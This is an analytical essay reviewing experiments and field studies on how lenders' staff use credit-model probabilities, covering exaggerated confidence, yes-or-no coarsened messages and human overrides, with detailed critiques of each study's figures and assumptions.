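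A higher correlation also doesn't mean better lending. For example, five applicants might have repayment probabilities of 20%, 55%, 65%, 80% and 95%. A participant who rates them 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 can expect a bonus of 25 cents, the highest expected bonus possible, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.85 with the probabilities. A participant who rates them 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 reaches a correlation of 0.97 but can expect only 16.5 cents. By the experiment's measure, the second participant relies on the model more appropriately, even though her expected bonus is a third lower.

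### What a displayed 3% does to a loan decision

The correction deliberately makes a calibrated model overconfident. For true repayment probabilities between 70% and 90%, the exact correction displays a number 7 to 12 points too high, which is more than the original network's average error. The justification is that people will mentally undo the exaggeration, so someone shown a 3% default risk will act as if it were 10%.

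An underwriter who compares the displayed risk with an approval line won't undo the correction. An applicant with a true default risk of 20% would be shown to her as having a 9% risk, the same as Ana's true risk. Because 9% is below the line of 11.8%, she would approve the loan, and the lender would lose €560 on average. If she approved everyone with a displayed risk of up to 11.8%, she would lend to people whose true risk was as high as 23%. The lender could lower the line to a displayed risk of 3.9% to match the correction, but then underwriters who apply the line would make the same decisions as they did without the correction.

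The same number may serve other purposes that require the true probability, such as setting an interest rate or estimating how much money the lender needs to cover losses. An interval would not help either unless the lender distorted it in the same way, because a displayed risk of 2.5% for Ana lies outside her interval of 4.8% to 16.2%.

### Can overstated confidence improve decisions?

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the strongest evidence for altering probabilities. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw a mark for the model's advice, and could then move their own mark. The "model's"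 advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first trained a model of human behaviour on several thousand such responses. It predicted whether a person would react to a piece of advice, which happened about half the time, and how far she would then move. They used it to find the exaggeration that should produce the best final answers. If *A* is the log-odds of the original probability, the displayed one is

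*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(*A*)(*α*|*A*| + *β*)))

Here *α* controls how fast displayed confidence rises with real confidence, and *β* sets a minimum. For example, with both set to 1, a 60% probability would appear as 80%. The formula never changes which answer the model predicts.

They then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and showed about half of them the exaggerated advice. They also repeated the painting and city tasks in the UK, with 50 people for each. There, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the painting task and 1.7 on the city task. With the US and UK results combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

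This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that people gave more correct answers. But it comes from tasks where people relied too little on advice that was more accurate than they were. Participants in the first round were right 64% to 73% of the time before they saw any advice, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. After seeing the unexaggerated advice, they still scored below it in all four tasks, so they would have done better by copying it. Exaggerating the advice moved their answers closer to it, and helped more in the tasks where the advice was better. If a model were less accurate than its readers, exaggerating its advice would make their answers worse.

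Neither paper tested a well-calibrated model against a badly calibrated one in the ordinary sense. Vodrahalli and colleagues call their unaltered advice roughly calibrated, but its error of 0.074 is higher than the 0.064 of the loan model that Nizri and colleagues call uncalibrated. The errors come from different data, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show how loosely researchers use the word "calibrated".

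The formula never changes which answer the model favours, but this guarantee also offers less protection in lending. If the question is which of two cities is in a photograph, all that matters is whether the probability is above or below 50%. With both parameters set to 1, the formula would show an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying as having a 92% chance. The model favours "repay" in both cases, but the lender should refuse her at 80% and approve her at 92%.

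Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead users and that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) respond to them with an experiment in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI system offered advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when correct advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and to reject correct advice labelled low confidence.

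This experiment supports calibration less directly than it seems to. Fregosi and colleagues reversed the model's confidence in some cases rather than overstating it in all of them, and reversing it destroys the information in the labels. The kind of exaggeration Vodrahalli and colleagues used keeps the model's predictions in the same order, so a reader can still tell stronger predictions from weaker ones. Every participant also saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

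A reader can learn to discount exaggerated numbers if she sees enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from a model's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and got immediate feedback. When the model was overconfident, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten of 50. The task was far easier than lending, because someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Still, an underwriter who learns over several years that a displayed 97% means 90% would discount the number twice if she also underweighted high probabilities, as prospect theory predicts. A new colleague would read the same number differently because she had not yet learned that correction.

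Understating a model's confidence may even be useful. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that it reduced the benefit of the model's advice because people ignored the advice too often. But in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), it made people better judges of their own uncertainty. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with a model that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. Only those who had seen understated confidence became better calibrated, mostly because they gave fewer extreme answers. They became no better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones.

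A lender that wanted underwriters to follow its model now and to judge well without it later would thus need to both exaggerate and understate the same prediction. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probability available and openly labelling any altered figure. None of these experiments tested such a display for loans, and it might well cancel the effect of the correction, because an underwriter who reads that 97% stands for 90% can use the 90%.

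## Loan specialists shown a probability or only a yes or no

Exaggerating a model's probabilities can make people follow it more closely, but it requires the lender to show its staff false numbers. The lender could instead tell them only whether the probability is above or below a cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with people who work in lending, whereas the experiments described so far relied mainly on lay participants. Coarsening means merging many scores into a few messages, so that a 51% and a 99% chance of repayment both become "above 50".

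### Fifty applications and five screens

The 149 participants were US loan officers, underwriters and processors (who prepare the files), with an average of 12 years in the field. About a third had worked at a bank or credit union. The researchers recruited most of them through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. About a quarter came from Prolific, where the researchers screened out people who seemed unfamiliar with the work. Participants took part in October and November 2024 for $16 to $40, plus ten cents for each correct decision.

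Participants judged real loan applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. Each application showed the loan amount, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and months in their current job. After ten practice decisions, each participant made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw a model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cut-off, along with the application. The cut-off was 30, 50 or 70, depending on the condition.

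A decision was correct if the specialist approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not. Both kinds of correct decision earned the same bonus, so specialists could expect to earn the most by approving everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying on time.

The model had an AUC of 0.79 and used everything on the application. The instructions to participants included this, along with the share of applicants who repay and the model's past performance. Once the score was known, a specialist's own reading of the application added no information about repayment, so she would have done best by copying the model.

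| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Repayment probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: best possible use of the model's score* | 82% |

Without the model, these professionals did less than two percentage points better than someone who approved every application. Seeing the probability added two points, which could be due to chance. Seeing the message with a cut-off of 50 added six points.

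The other two cut-offs show that simplicity alone did not help. With a cut-off of 70, the specialist sees "below" for an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, who should be approved. With a cut-off of 30, the specialist sees "above" for an applicant with a 40% chance, who should be refused.

All the applicants had once received a loan from another lender, Home Credit, so its staff had already rejected the people they thought were the worst applicants. This gave specialists who are good at spotting hopeless applications little chance to show it.

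### How much better is "above 50"?

The four-point lead over the full probability has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Part of the lead came from which applications participants happened to get in each condition. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for this, the lead shrank to 2.9 points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 5.6. Among the 96 participants recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted lead was 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant.

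The researchers cut the planned sample from 300 people to 150 shortly before they started, according to the American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). With 149 people, the experiment would detect a true lead of three points only about half the time.

The paper describes the improvement in two ways that don't quite match. Its introduction credits the message with closing 40% of the gap between the results with the full probability and the best possible result. The results section puts this at more than a third, and adds that the message closed more than half of the gap that remained without any model. The main results give lower figures:

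with the full probability as the starting point: (73.8 − 69.8) / (82 − 69.8) = 33%

with no model as the starting point: (73.8 − 67.8) / (82 − 67.8) = 42%

The higher figures match a table in the appendix, where accuracy with the message is 74.9%. That table leaves out about a fifth of the decisions made with the message or the probability, which suggests that it covers only cases in which specialists read the application and recorded their own estimate before seeing anything from the model. By subtraction, specialists were right roughly 69% of the time in the remaining cases with either display. Each display had fewer than 300 such decisions, so the difference from the main result may be due to chance. But a lender that doesn't ask its staff for an estimate first can't be sure of the same benefit.

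The regression statistics also imply that the experiment used only about 50 different applications, so all participants probably judged the same ones. If so, "82%" means that the model was correct on about 41 of them. On another 50 applications it could easily be correct on 37 or 45, and the gap left to close would change too.

### Counting the same file twice

The specialists relied on the model too little. When they saw the full probability, they refused about one in eight applicants with a score above 66 and approved about one in eight with a score below 34. By Guo and colleagues' benchmark, they should have followed the model's prediction whenever their own judgment differed from it, because they had no information that wasn't also available to the model.

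Long experience seems to have made little difference to how well they read an application. Without the model, specialists with above-median experience were right 68.5% of the time and the others 67.4%. (The paper mentions a gap of eight points, apparently because it compares regression estimates that refer to one particular application.)

Most participants also understood the bonus scheme. They approved loans when their own final estimate of the chance of repayment was above 50% and refused them when it was below. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from how they made that estimate.

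Dreyfuss and Hoong illustrate how this can happen with correlation neglect, which is the mistake of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. Suppose that two-thirds of applicants repay, so the odds of repayment are 2 to 1 before anyone looks at a file. The model gives an applicant a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5. A specialist who has read the same file would have said 40%, or odds of 0.67. If the two judgements came from separate evidence, she could combine them by multiplying the odds and dividing by 2, because both already include the starting odds:

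1.5 × 0.67 / 2 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 are a 33% chance, so she refuses the loan. But the model's prediction already reflects everything she read, so her 40% adds no information. The right figure is still 60%, and she should approve.

Now suppose she sees only "above 50" and knows that 80% of the applicants who get this message repay. An 80% chance is odds of 4, so she calculates 4 × 0.67 / 2 = 1.33, or 57%. She makes the same mistake as before but approves the loan, because the 80% also covers much stronger applicants. The next table adds two more applicants and assumes that 20% of all applicants who get the message "below 50" repay.

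| Model's score | Her own reading | Her conclusion from the score | Her conclusion from the message | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 33%, refuse | 57%, approve | Approve |
| 45% | 75% | 55%, approve | 27%, refuse | Refuse |
| 95% | 10% | 51%, approve | 18%, refuse | Approve |

Reducing the probability to a yes or no removes information that matters for the last applicant. A score of 95% would have outweighed the specialist's low opinion of him, but knowing only that the score is above 50% does not. Such cases should be rare when the model and the specialist use the same file, because their assessments will seldom differ so much.

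The argument for showing only a yes or no doesn't depend on this particular mistake. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the full probability is best for someone who combines information perfectly. If a loan specialist doesn't, and the lender knows how she assessed the application, a suitable yes-or-no message leads to better decisions than the full probability.

The specialist whose own reading is 40%, for example, approves only if the model's score is at least 75%, which is the score needed to bring her combined estimate up to 50%. A message with a cut-off of 75% would leave all her decisions unchanged. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 70%, most scores in the "above" group are still high enough to persuade her, so she follows the message and approves applicants with scores between 70% and 75% whom she would otherwise refuse. The lender can keep lowering the cut-off until it reaches 50%, or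 until "above" no longer persuades her.

In practice the lender won't know each specialist's reading. The proof's approximate answer is then to put the cut-off where someone who saw only the model's score would switch from refusing to approving. This works if small changes in the cut-off hardly affect who follows the message, and if the people who follow it have seen fairly typical applications. With equal rewards for both kinds of correct decision, the cut-off is 50.

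### Does the explanation fit the data?

In the example, a specialist follows either message if her own estimate is between 33% and 89%. Outside that range, she is sure enough to ignore one of them. The actual participants tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Otherwise, they relied on their own judgement.

As the explanation predicts, the gains were also largest for applicants with scores from 34 to 66. Specialists were right about these applicants 66.3% of the time with the message and 57.8% with the probability. When a specialist's own reading was below 34%, the message didn't help. For scores above 66, specialists refused slightly more applicants with the message than with the probability (14.0% compared with 12.8%). One would expect more refusals when a vaguer message replaces a strong score, though the difference is small enough to be due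 to chance.

The data can't show that correlation neglect is the cause, because someone who discounts a computer's advice would behave much the same way. To tell such biases apart, Dreyfuss and Hoong gave participants short puzzles. In one, Ann and Bob each estimate the weight of a bucket and tell Charlie, who hasn't seen it. Ann's estimate is 70 pounds and Charlie's is 40. The best answer is 40, because Charlie's estimate already includes Ann's, but people often average the two and answer 55. The message's lead over the probability was 5.2 points among participants who double-counted more on this puzzle and 2.6 among the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper concludes that this measure did not affect the results.

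Another puzzle asked how likely a bicycle was to be defective after a human inspector or an AI system, each right 75% of the time, had rejected it. The 36 participants who gave the AI system the most weight relative to the inspector did 2.7 points worse on the loans with the message than with the probability, while the other 113 did 4.4 points better. This fits the idea that showing the message instead of the probability helps people who are reluctant to follow a machine. However, the evidence is weak, because the researchers compared participants in ten such ways and the results for these two groups imply a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between them.

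The message may also have worked because it began with "Yes" or "No" and so sounded like advice, while the probability came with no suggestion of what to do. A condition that showed "60%, above 50" would have separated the effect of a clear recommendation from the effect of hiding the number. If that display worked equally well, a lender could keep the probability on the screen.

Whatever the cause, the loan specialists were overconfident in their own reading of the file, and they made better decisions when information about the model was withheld. Lay participants in earlier experiments would also have scored higher by copying the model, so professional experience did not remove this problem. Showing the specialists more reasons to doubt the model would probably have made the problem worse, at least where the model has all the information they have.

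### Which display did the specialists want?

Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the cut-off of 50, about three seconds less than with the probability (p = 0.042), so their better decisions did not come from spending more time on them.

At the end, the 149 participants chose what help they wanted for two more decisions. Sixty-nine chose the probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no message with a cut-off they could set, and 35 chose no model. Those who chose no model were older on average, and 40% of them had never used AI, compared with about 20% of the others. Many who chose the message wanted a cut-off above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this reflects training, since lenders often teach staff to pick out clearly good applicants. But the cut-off of 70 had produced the lowest accuracy of all five conditions.

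Participants also said how much of the ten-cent reward for a correct decision they would give up for each kind of help. Those who chose the message would pay an average of 3.8 cents per decision for it. But the message with a cut-off of 50 had raised accuracy by six percentage points, which is worth 0.6 cents per decision, and even perfect use of the model would have been worth only about 1.4 cents. Perhaps they wanted to save effort, or expected the message to help far more than it did.

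The amounts people offered to pay didn't always match their choices either. Those who chose the probability offered an average of 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for a yes-or-no message. With so little money at stake, these figures are better evidence that people wanted help in general than of which display they valued most.

### An officer who knows something the model does not

In the experiment, the specialists' own judgement could only get in the way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how this changes when the person has information of her own. It studies someone who estimates a quantity from her own reading and a model's, and who wrongly treats them as independent. Her expected squared error is

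1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ / *T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

Here *τ*₀, *τ*ₕ and *τ*ₐ are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of her prior knowledge, her reading and the model's reading, and *λ* is the overlap between the two readings. If the three precisions are 1, 1 and 4, the expected error is 0.20 for the model alone and 0.50 for the person alone. If her reading is just a noisier version of the model's, *λ* is 0.25 and combining the two gives an error of 0.22, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the model, as in the loan experiment. If her reading is entirely separate evidence, *λ* is zero and the combined error falls to 0.17, below the model's 0.20.

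A loan officer who has evidence the model lacks may also need to see the probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose she learns that an applicant's employer is in trouble, and that this halves the odds of repayment. If the model gave a 60% chance of repayment, the chance falls to 43%, so she should refuse. If it gave 90%, the chance falls only to 82%, so she should still approve. If she sees only "above 50%", and 80% of such applicants repay, she will estimate the chance at 67% in both cases and approve both.

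Small-business lenders often depend on knowledge such as a loan officer's impression of the owner. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of such lending, found that people add value to a model's decisions under some conditions and destroy it under others. A lender would need to know which conditions apply before hiding the probability from its loan officers.

Even here, many of the specialists may have thought they had private knowledge. After the block with the full probability, they estimated how many decisions they would get right with only the model, with only the application and with both. Those who thought they had less insight to add gained 7.4 points from the message compared with having no model, while the others gained 4.2. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it suggests a practical problem, because officers who wrongly believe they have extra knowledge are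 also the most likely to ask for the full probability.

Evidence from another task also counts against a general rule that less detail is better. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarsening the model's scores for people who used them to check facts. The two studies differ in several ways. The fact-checkers were recruited through Prolific and were not professionals, and the coarsened display showed them the average score in each range instead of "above" or "below".

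### When a default costs more than a refusal

The equal rewards set the cut-off much lower than most lenders could accept. Ana and Ben's lender needs at least an 88.2% chance of repayment. If it approved everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, and 80% of them repaid, it would lose an average of €560 per loan.

The theory allows for this, since the lender can move the cut-off to 88.2, but that would change the message's effect. In the example above, "above 50" turned even odds into odds of 4 for an applicant right at the cut-off. Scores above 88.2 can vary only a little. If applicants in that group repay 94% of the time on average, the message roughly doubles the odds for the weakest of them, from 7.5 to about 16. Applicants just below the cut-off would get the same message as applicants who are almost certain to default. Coarsening would therefore do less to get borderline good applicants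 approved and more to get borderline bad ones refused.

The experiment also allowed only two decisions. An underwriter at work can often ask for documents or pass the case on, so she needs to know whether more information could change the decision. Ana and Ben both have a 91% chance of repaying, so both would get "above", but checking the true default rate behind the estimate could be worth €20 or more for Ana and almost nothing for Ben. Neither the message nor the full probability shows that difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong never showed an interval, so their results do not show whether one would have helped specialists decide when to check or just given them another excuse to ignore the model.

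A third message could mark the cases that need checking. The US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give lenders software that sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". But "refer" would separate Ana from Ben only if it depended on the interval as well as the score.

### A separate cut-off for each specialist

Some specialists followed the model closely and others hardly at all, so the best message may differ from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each participant's decisions to estimate how much weight she gave the model under each display, then simulated her decisions on 1,000 other applications. In the simulation, the best cut-off was 50 for 55% of specialists, 70 for 30% and 30 for 15%. They predicted that using these individual cut-offs would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points compared with giving everyone a cut-off of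 50.

That prediction rests on only ten decisions per specialist with each display, and the researchers knew the specialist's own prior assessment for only about eight of them. Their statistical method uses data from similar specialists to reduce the risk of mistaking luck for a stable habit, but it can't eliminate that risk. It also assigns nearly a third of the specialists a cut-off that produced the worst results overall.

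Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test the idea on 200 to 300 loan staff. Participants first judge applications under five displays, and the researchers use those decisions to choose a personal display for half of them. Another quarter get the cut-off of 50, and the remaining quarter get whichever display did best on average in the first stage. The researchers added this last group in May 2025, along with a rule for excluding people based on their first-stage performance (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The extra group makes the test harder to pass, because personal cut-offs now have to beat the best single display as well as the cut-off of 50, which theory favours.

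The researchers planned to finish the experiment in June 2025. Their registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. The paper has a newer version, which MIT Sloan's *Ruru Hoong* page dates to September 2025. A later abstract of *Calibrated Coarsening* repeats the claim that personal cut-offs can improve decisions further but reports no test of them.

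## Overrides at working lenders: evidence from the field

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had ten cents at stake in each decision and knew only what was in the file. At a working lender, more money is at stake in an override, and the person who makes it may have spoken to the borrower. Field studies can therefore test whether overrides improve a lender's results. The available studies cover how freely staff can depart from a model and whether they see the reasons for its predictions. None tests the effect of showing an interval or any other measure of confidence.

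### Making overrides easier

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report a randomised trial in *Machine + Man* with 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a credit information platform. Its neural network predicted whether each business customer would pay on time, turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100, and used the score to recommend a credit line. At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended credit line. Staff could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive", and an email and a webinar told them to do this if they had private information about a customer. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

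Before the trial, lenders could already depart from the model's recommended credit line, and the amount a customer owed differed from it by about 51% on average in both groups. But most lenders used the Credit2B report in their loan approval paperwork, and some needed a senior manager's consent to deviate from it. Moving the slider changed the credit line in the report itself, so the paperwork matched the decision. The trial therefore mainly tested the effect of making overrides easier and encouraging staff to make them.

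Over the next three months, the gap between loans and recommendations grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. The difference was 13 points when Costello and colleagues compared loans to the same customer in the same month. Staff made many small cuts and fewer, much larger increases. The researchers found no change in total lending but could not rule out a rise or fall of up to about 30%. Credit2B did not record how staff moved the slider, so the researchers inferred these moves from what customers owed.

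### Did the overrides improve repayment?

Costello and colleagues report that late payment fell 13% more in the slider group over the following two months. "Late" here means 1 to 30 days overdue, which is much milder than the 90 days in the Basel definition of default. The average credit score of the slider group's customers also rose 2.8 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores came from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data.

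The share of credit that lenders passed to collection agencies fell by 0.6 percentage points more in the slider group. Only about 0.6% of that group's customers were in collection at the start, so either the slider prevented nearly all such cases or the two figures measure different things.

Some of the improvement may have come from the way the researchers measured it. They held each lender's December mix of customers fixed and checked whether those customers did better in January and February. In December, the slider group had moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Low scores tend to recover a little because some follow a run of bad luck. A lender that picked low-scoring customers at random would therefore also have seen its portfolio improve by this measure. Comparing the losses per dollar lent in January and February would avoid this problem.

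The results for different types of customer are also hard to reconcile. Late payment fell by 13% overall, but it fell by only 5% among customers with few suppliers and rose by 25% among those with many. An overall change should normally lie between the changes in the two groups. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, though it doesn't prove an error, because the estimates for the two groups are imprecise and the regressions may cover different sets of lenders.

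Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly accepted more risk from customers with many suppliers to win their business. They report that sales orders rose 68% more in the slider group, but converting the logarithms exactly gives nearly 100%, with a plausible range from 4% to about 270%. Trade credit pays for goods, so it would be strange for orders to double while total credit stayed the same. The true rise was probably much smaller.

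The trial lasted only a few months, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, because assignment was random, the trial is good evidence that staff override more when overriding is easy, but weaker evidence that their overrides reduce late payment.

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used Lending Club's records from 2007 to 2020 to test whether human changes to a model's output contain information about risk. An algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and staff then verified some applications, including some that the company picked at random. Verified borrowers paid higher rates than unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles, and the amount that staff had added helped predict default even after controlling for the algorithm's own rate.

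A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. To test whether this explained the defaults, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to Lending Club's funding, which changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to any one borrower's risk. If high rates were the main cause, borrowers whose rates rose because of the shock should have defaulted more often. The researchers conclude that staff had mostly identified people who were already riskier. The comparison is valid only if the shock affected defaults through interest rates alone, and not, for example, by changing who applied or who got a loan.

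The random checks are also crucial because Lending Club verified other applications that it thought needed review. If the data don't separate the two groups, the verified borrowers may be riskier for reasons missing from their credit profiles, even if the staff added nothing. Woo and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people process the same information differently from an algorithm. But verification could also give staff new information, such as that an applicant has overstated her income.

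### Overriding the right cases

Useful overrides may be rare. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loans with the help of a model. Lu describes the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview published by his university's ASU News. The model was highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The researchers varied whether evaluators could also see the main factors behind its recommendation.

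Evaluators who saw these reasons chose better cases in which to disagree with the model, though they did not disagree much more often. The gains came mostly when the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant and list a steady job and low debts among its main reasons. An evaluator can notice that something is wrong without knowing how the model works.

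The effect of overrides on accuracy depends on which cases evaluators choose. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications. It outputs contradictory reasons for 50 of them and is wrong on 30 of those 50. An evaluator who reverses the model on these 50 corrects 30 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. An evaluator who reverses it on 50 random applications can expect to correct five mistakes and make 45 new ones, which lowers accuracy to 86%. Both override the model 5% of the time, so a lender that tracks only the override rate could not tell them apart.

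Lu says that the overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of loans that went bad, but that too much disagreement made decisions worse. He doesn't give the size of these effects, so his account doesn't show how much a lender would gain. He also doesn't explain in the interview how the researchers got repayment records for the applicants they counted as wrongly refused.

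ASU News introduces the study as evidence that loan officers do better when someone encourages them to question AI. Lu describes a narrower difference, which is whether the evaluators saw the model's reasons. A lender that only told its staff to be more sceptical might get more overrides like the random ones in the example.

Private information can also help staff pick the right cases to override. In the slider trial, late payment fell mainly among private companies without a Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, for which a model has little data. For listed companies and for private ones with such an account, the slider group did no better than the control group. Staff also commented more often on customers whose loans differed a lot from the recommendation (18%, compared with 6% for the others). One comment reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer", and a model may have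 no data on such a loss until the payments stop.

Costello and colleagues chose these customer groups based on earlier theories. They also used machine learning to search for the groups in which the slider had the largest effect on how much lenders changed credit lines, and found similar customers. But that search doesn't confirm where the changes did the most good.

### What would the model have earned alone?

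*The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers alone made its lending decisions until 2020, and a model alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, based on more than 20,000 variables. An officer then interviews the applicant online, typically for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

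The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The officers also offered larger loans than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with 127,000), charged lower interest rates (14.5%, compared with 18.2%) and set longer terms (25 months, compared with 17).

The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and the researchers estimate it would have earned 12,109 by following the model. The average gain across loans was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and the officers did worse than the model on about 43% of loans.

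Nobody can observe what the model would have earned alone, so the researchers estimated it. They assumed that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the loan the model recommended as on the one the officer approved. In a discussion of the paper published by ABFER (2026), an Asian network for finance research, the discussant calls this the most troubling assumption, because the two loans differ in size, length and interest rate. If larger loans raised the lender's losses by even 0.2% of the amount lent, the average gain would disappear. For applicants the model rejected, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and most of the sample depends on this assumption.

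An example in the paper shows how much the result depends on what the customer would have borrowed under the model's limit. The loans are credit lines, so customers choose how much of their limit to borrow. The model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933. The researchers assumed that the customer would have borrowed half as much under the model's limit, earning the lender 3,491, so they credit the officer with the difference of 2,442. But the customer could have borrowed the same 100,000 under the model's limit. At the model's higher rate, the lender would then have earned about 6,982, and the officer's change would have cost it about 1,049.

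To support their assumption, the researchers show that customers with higher limits borrow more. But this could also happen if officers give higher limits to customers who want more money. The results were much weaker when the researchers assumed instead that customers would have borrowed the same amount whenever the model's limit allowed it.

The paper is mainly about the conditions under which officers add to or subtract from the model's profit. The table shows how much higher or lower their estimated contribution was under each condition, as a percentage of the amount lent.

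| Condition | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| The comment discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| The comment mentioned support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| The comment explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
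| The officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| The employee who took the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| The officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| The officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
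| The officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

The researchers attribute the positive results to soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. But officers write these comments to justify their decisions, and an officer who wants to lend far above the model's recommendation has more to justify. Lending more also usually counts as adding profit under the study's main assumption. Comments and estimated profit could therefore rise together even if the comments contained nothing useful. When the researchers assumed that borrowing didn't depend on the limit, only two of the five positive results remained statistically significant.

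The negative results for shared origins, remote areas and slow days still held under that assumption. They suggest that officers sometimes favour people from their own province, supervise distant colleagues less closely and approve weak loans to keep up with others. The company encouraged this last habit by showing everyone's progress on a large screen.

The researchers take document requests as a sign that officers distrust algorithms. The poorer results also fit the double counting that Dreyfuss and Hoong described. However, officers may ask for documents mainly when an application already looks doubtful. The link between document requests and poorer results was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other conditions.

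In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers on both the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each. After that, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and shared origins and remote areas were associated with smaller losses. But officers did even worse than before on loans to people who had also borrowed elsewhere, and on loans for which they asked to see the model's documents. Greater responsibility for defaults may have made them rely more on their own judgement where the model was better. The company separated its approval and sales departments at about the same time, so the new rules may not have caused these changes.

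### From overrides to uncertainty displays

Costello and colleagues considered that lenders might read the slider as an uncertainty display, taking a wide range of possible credit lines to mean that the model was very uncertain and a narrow range to mean that it was precise. Their results were similar when they accounted for the range. But Credit2B set the range with a confidential formula and did not vary it at random, so the trial can't show how staff would respond to a range that reflected the model's uncertainty.

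Nobody seems to have published a field trial that randomly shows some working loan staff an interval, or any other confidence display, and then tracks the loans. A lender may have run one privately. For now, the effects of these displays on lenders' profits and on borrowers can only be inferred from other kinds of evidence.

The slider trial suggests that staff have doubts about a model and act on those doubts when overriding becomes easier. An interval could also make overriding easier if officers can cite it to justify a decision to a manager. In that case, more overrides would not be evidence that officers had understood the interval.

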